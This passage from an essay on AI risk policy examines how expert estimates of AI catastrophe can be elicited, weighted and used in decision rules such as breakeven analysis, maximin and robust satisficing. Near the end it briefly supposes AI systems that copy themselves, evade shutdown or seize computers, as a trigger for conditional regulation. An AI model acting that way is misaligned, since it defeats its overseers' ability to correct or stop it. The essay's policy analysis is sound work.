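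The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) tells teams to leave out interpretations they consider indefensible, rather than include them with a token weight. It also says that no quantitative test can prove that a team has represented the right range. Reviewers can confirm only that the team considered the relevant evidence, justified its decisions and followed the process. The procedure has been good at producing estimates that regulators accept, and US plant operators used it to re-examine their earthquake hazards after Fukushima. But it is hard to check whether the estimates are accurate for earthquakes expected only once in a million years, because they are so rarely observed.

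Seismologists have records of past events, including instrument readings of small earthquakes and geological traces of large ones. AI forecasters have no such records of AI catastrophe, but they could still use SSHAC's procedure. The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting what others would say, whereas SSHAC's experts judge which views the evidence can support. If a sceptic and a concerned forecaster each had to describe and weight the whole range of defensible views on AI, their answers might be quite close. Or they might disagree about which views are defensible. LeCun and Soares would each be tempted to exclude the other's view, and it would be hard to find a facilitator whom both sides trusted to decide.

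### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts to decide how much weight to give each one's judgment. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) reprints a volcanologist's account of using it on Montserrat, a small Caribbean island whose volcano began releasing bursts of steam and ash in 1995. Scientists disagreed about whether these would lead to a deadly eruption, and the authorities had to set warning levels and decide whether to evacuate people.

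The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows and they do not. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of true values will fall below the range, 45% between its bottom and the median, 45% between the median and its top, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares *pᵢ* and the shares that actually occur *sᵢ*. With N questions, the mismatch is

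2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. On 20 questions, an expert whose ranges miss the true value twice, once on each side, can score 1. With three misses on each side and the rest evenly split, the score is about 0.1, and with six on each side it is about one in a million. The organiser multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and usually gives no weight to experts below a cut-off. A few experts can therefore receive nearly all the weight.

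In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the others to check the results. On a measure that combines accuracy and precision, performance weighting beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

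Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that weighting experts unequally helps much, because expertise is hard to measure validly. An expert may do well on the test questions and badly on the question that matters. This objection is much stronger for AI catastrophe than for volcanoes, because volcanologists can be tested on other eruptions. AI experts would have to be tested on things like benchmark scores and company revenues, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that weights based on those questions would suit forecasts of catastrophe.

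### How people react to conflicting experts

An official could tell the public that one group of experts puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, or that experts agree only that the chance is somewhere between the two. Experiments suggest people would react differently to these statements. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson reported that people generally preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who were precise but contradicted each other, and that they found the conflicting sources less credible.

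In a 2011 study, Laure Cabantous and colleagues told some American insurers that experts agreed on a range of probabilities for a loss, and told others that experts gave different exact probabilities. Insurers charged more in both cases than when the probability was well specified. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires the pattern was reversed.

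A catastrophe may seem less well understood when experts disagree about its probability than when they all endorse the same, equally wide range. That reaction could be reasonable if disagreement is a sign that some of the experts are incompetent or biased. But a report's wording could also produce it, so people's feeling that conflicting experts know nothing is only weak evidence of the experts' ignorance.

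### Structured estimates of AI cyber risk

Researchers have begun to use structured methods on narrower questions about AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In these attacks, criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or to not publish it. The study's model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

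Most of the starting values came from data on attacks from before criminals made much use of AI. The experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They answered again after an online discussion.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability of 50% can at most double, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, but others did not. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges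 varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues ran a simulation in which each run used a single expert's estimates for all the factors, which avoids the mixing problem in Bates's survey. They also had a language model play five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

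Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to work for biological weapons and loss of control too, but acknowledge that any such model is hard to validate while there is so little data on harm caused by AI. For ransomware, the experts could start from real attacks and estimate how much AI would multiply them. There are almost no real cases of loss of control to start from, so the experts would have to estimate the starting value too.

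## What the spread changes in a decision about advanced AI

Better methods may narrow the estimates later, but governments are making AI policy now. The disagreement affects only some of their choices, because two people with very different estimates can still have reason to support the same measure.

### When the estimates lead to different choices

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would destroy something worth L. A measure that costs c and removes a share r of the risk prevents an expected loss of r × p × L. A government that maximises expected value should therefore adopt it if

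p > c/(rL)

This gives the 2% threshold for the restriction that sacrifices 1% of the value of the future and halves the risk. A weaker measure might remove only a tenth of the risk. If it sacrifices 0.1% of L, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so a forecaster who puts that chance at 0.12% should oppose it and one who puts it at 20% should support it. If it sacrifices 0.001% of L, the threshold falls to 0.01% and both should support it. If it sacrifices 3% of L, the threshold is 30% and both should oppose it.

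The government therefore needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold. In *We simply do not know*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a similar method called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can go ahead without knowing how likely each amount in that range is.

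In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) worked out a fuller version for the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over roughly the next decade and that spending could halve it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of roughly 0.25%, which again falls between the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study.

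Jones also ran ten million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and most of the other assumptions varied too. The best level of spending was zero in a third of them, but the average was 8.1% of GDP. A government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth, and the best single choice may not be the average of the best choices in each simulation.

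### What the threshold leaves out

People who agree about p can still disagree about L. Suppose L covers only people alive today, and a measure that costs 0.1% of L is worth taking if p is above 1%. Someone who also counts future generations might think L is a thousand times as large. That would lower the threshold to 0.001%, and even a sceptic who puts p at 0.12% should then support the measure. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot use this reasoning to guide policy, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

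A decision about a measure also has to account for any benefits of AI that people would lose. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks only how much to spend on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers whether to build it at all. In one version of its model, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year if it goes well and kills everyone immediately if it does not. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

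| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Forecaster at 0.12% | Forecaster at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Build | Build |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Build | Don't build |
| 2 | 0.001% | Don't build | Don't build |

The two forecasters reach different decisions only in the middle row, which the model's creators consider the realistic one. Moving the coefficient from 1 to 2 changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000, while the two forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about 170. A dispute that seems to be about the chance of catastrophe may therefore be partly about how much people would gain from being much richer.

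A measure can also create risks. Suppose the cheap measure with a threshold of 0.01% also adds a 0.02% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps by giving the lead in AI to a less careful country. Its threshold then rises to 0.21%, so the sceptic should now oppose it.

Forecasters may also disagree about r. Someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe because nobody knows how to control an AI's goals might expect a modest safety rule to remove only a thousandth of the risk. If the rule costs 0.1% of L, they should reject it, while someone at 5% who expects the same rule to remove a tenth of the risk should support it. A person's p(doom) is therefore an unreliable guide to the policies they will favour.

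### Decision rules for a range of probabilities

An official who has a range of 0.12% to 20%, and no way to weight the values in it, cannot always use the threshold. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two steps for choosing in this situation. The first is to discard any option that another option matches or beats whatever the truth turns out to be. This rules out refusing the measure with a threshold of 0.01%, because adopting it is better at every probability in the range. The second step is to choose among the remaining options. Researchers have found reasonable rules for this choice but no best one. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

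One rule, maximin applied to expected values, judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. This is the rule that Elga's argument about the two bets does not count against. The lowest values here are always at 20%, so the government adopts any measure with a threshold below 20%.

Under another rule, minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose worst mistake would lose the least. Suppose a measure costs 1.5% of L and removes a tenth of the risk, so its threshold for adoption is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Adopting it when the chance is 0.12% would lose nearly 1.5% of L in expectation compared with refusing, while refusing it when the chance is 20% would lose only 0.5% of L compared with adopting. The government should therefore refuse the measure under minimax regret, although it should adopt it under maximin over expected values.

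For a yes-or-no choice like this one, both rules amount to using a single probability. Maximin over expected values uses the top of the range, and minimax regret uses the midpoint, about 10%. Officials who chose a range because they could not justify a single number may therefore still end up acting on one.

A more permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. Under this rule, the government may adopt or refuse the measure with a threshold of 1%, because adopting is best at 20% and refusing is best at 0.12%. A stricter rule allows only options that are best at every probability in the range, so it rules out both.

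If a forecaster who says one in a million joins the panel, maximin over expected values gives the same answers as before, and the midpoint hardly changes. Maximin's answers would stay the same even if every forecaster but the one at 20% moved close to zero. But the permissive rule now allows the government to refuse even the measure with a threshold of 0.01%, and the strict rule no longer allows it to do anything. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that one or two extreme probabilities can decide the outcome under all of these rules except minimax regret, which they do not discuss in detail. A policy's performance at moderate probabilities should surely matter too.

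They are more sympathetic to robust satisficing, which Lempert and colleagues recommend for deep uncertainty. The government sets a standard for acceptable performance and chooses the option that meets it over the widest range of probabilities. Suppose it will accept an expected loss, including the cost of any measure, of up to 5% of L. Doing nothing meets that standard if the chance of catastrophe is at most 5%. The measure that costs 0.1% of L meets it up to about 5.4%, and the restriction that halves the risk meets it up to 8%, so the government would choose the restriction. But if it will accept a loss of only 1%, doing nothing is better than the restriction, whose cost alone uses up the allowance and which therefore fails at any probability above zero. The government doesn't have to choose a probability under this rule, but its choice of standard can matter just as much.

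The table shows what each rule implies for three measures that remove a tenth of the risk, compared with doing nothing. In the last column, the range starts at one in a million instead of 0.12%.

| Rule | Threshold 0.01% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 15% | Threshold 0.01%, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over expected values | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Minimax regret | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse | Adopt |
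| Best at some probability | Adopt | Either | Either | Either |
| Best at every probability | Adopt | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Robust satisficing, 5% standard | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse | Adopt |

Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If we instead choose the option that is best over the largest part of the range, similar options can split the vote. In their example, 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a tax combined with subsidies. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins. Approval voting avoids this as long as the standard for acceptability is fixed in advance. Lempert and colleagues judge each option by how far it falls short of the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the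 others wins.

Another problem is that "the largest part of the range" depends on how size is measured. The restriction that halves the risk is the best choice at every probability above 2%. That is about 90% of the range from 0.12% to 20% if every percentage point counts equally, but only 45% if every order of magnitude does. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that choosing a measure amounts to assigning probabilities to the probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty are supposed to be unable to do. They suggest replying that if no single probability is correct, the measure is not a chance that any of them is correct. But they are unsure how many people this will persuade, since researchers in the field often write as if there is a correct probability that nobody knows.

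### From disagreement to maximin

None of these rules is ordinary maximin, which ignores probabilities. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk, or half of it, leaves catastrophe possible. The worst outcome is no better with the measure than without it, so maximin gives no reason to adopt even the restriction. It would support a measure that made catastrophe impossible, such as a perfectly enforced worldwide ban on superintelligence, almost regardless of its drawbacks. But most real policies only make catastrophe less likely, and assessing the value of that requires considering probabilities.

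Even for a perfect ban, the spread of estimates is a weak reason to use maximin. *We simply do not know* distinguishes "pure" uncertainty, in which nobody can assign any probability, from bounded uncertainty, in which the probability lies within known limits. An official who accepts the range of 0.12% to 20% faces bounded uncertainty. Sunstein seems to think the risk from AI may be closer to pure uncertainty, and asks how anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance of horrific harm within 50 years. His question is a good reason to doubt all four numbers, but someone who cannot choose between them may still be able to rule out a probability of one in a billion.

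*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in four kinds of case. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might support the same precautions. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. The later article adds that even without probabilities, regulators can often compare what is at stake. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not cost too much. For example, banning a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million would be foolish.

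AI clearly meets the first of these conditions, since extinction is far worse than going without a useful technology. It probably fails the other two. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Someone who expects little from advanced AI could still accept the argument, but they would need to defend that expectation, and disagreement about extinction doesn't support it.

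The main objection to maximin is that it can require enormous sacrifices to avoid very unlikely disasters. Economists argued against Rawls that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow the rule. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities, but he accepts that the objection could hold when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they should not act as if they knew nothing about it. The same objection applies to AI if the estimates put even rough limits on the probability of catastrophe.

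A government also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society facing at least ten catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards of known probability. If it followed maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophic hazards and might have nothing left to prevent extremely bad events with a 90% chance of happening. To divide its money sensibly, it would need some idea of which catastrophes are more likely.

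### Opposite policies from the same uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because the estimates are unreliable, governments should not restrict AI development. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from a similar premise, the lack of scientific consensus, but conclude that governments must regulate. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and argue that the right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows how large it is.

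Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Druzin and colleagues mostly about who must produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, while Druzin and colleagues hold that uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is so great. The spread of estimates cannot settle who is right, so anyone who cites it in favour of either policy also relies on a premise about fairness or caution.

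Both arguments also need some information about the risk. Druzin and colleagues say that experts generally agree it is not zero, but this alone supports only measures that have almost no downside. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

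Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. This test is safe but demanding. The measure that costs 0.001% of L and is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01% would fail it unless it had other benefits, even though both the sceptical and the concerned groups have reason to support it.

Some policies make sense whether AI progress is slow or rapid. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report to the FBI $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Cheap, effective defences against cyberattacks would be worth having in either case, and might also make it harder for a dangerous AI to seize computers.

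### Agreement on direction

Forecasters who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what would increase it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimists and pessimists on LEAP expected faster AI progress to raise the risk of catastrophe, because society would have less time to adapt. Panelists disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought earlier, smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time.

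This kind of agreement can help a government choose between measures with similar costs, but not decide how much to spend. Suppose a sceptic thinks rapid progress would raise the risk from 0.02% to 0.1%, and a concerned forecaster thinks it would raise the risk from 4% to 20%. Both expect a fivefold increase, the same as in LEAP's median forecasts for 2100. If a policy could turn rapid progress into slow progress without changing anything else, the sceptic should be willing to give up 0.08% of L for it and the concerned forecaster 16%, or 200 times as much. Both amounts must cover the benefits that slower progress would delay or prevent, as well as the policy's direct costs.

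People can agree that rapid progress is more dangerous without agreeing that governments should slow it down. The panel compared two possible futures, which may differ in many ways besides speed, and did not estimate the effect of a particular law. A badly designed restriction might slow careful companies and leave careless ones alone. Participants in the 2023 study were also split on whether explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

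Governments may act before forecasters agree more than they do now. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

Legislators could use what forecasters do agree on by passing a law that takes effect only if a specified danger appears. The trigger could be the finding, discussed in the 2023 study, that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. That finding would leave the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe at 1% and the median concerned participant's at 25%. Suppose the law then imposed a measure that removes a tenth of the remaining risk and costs slightly less than 0.1% of L. Both groups would have reason to support the measure after the finding. The sceptics could agree to the law today because they think it will almost certainly never take effect,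 and the concerned group could agree because they see a one-in-four chance that it will.
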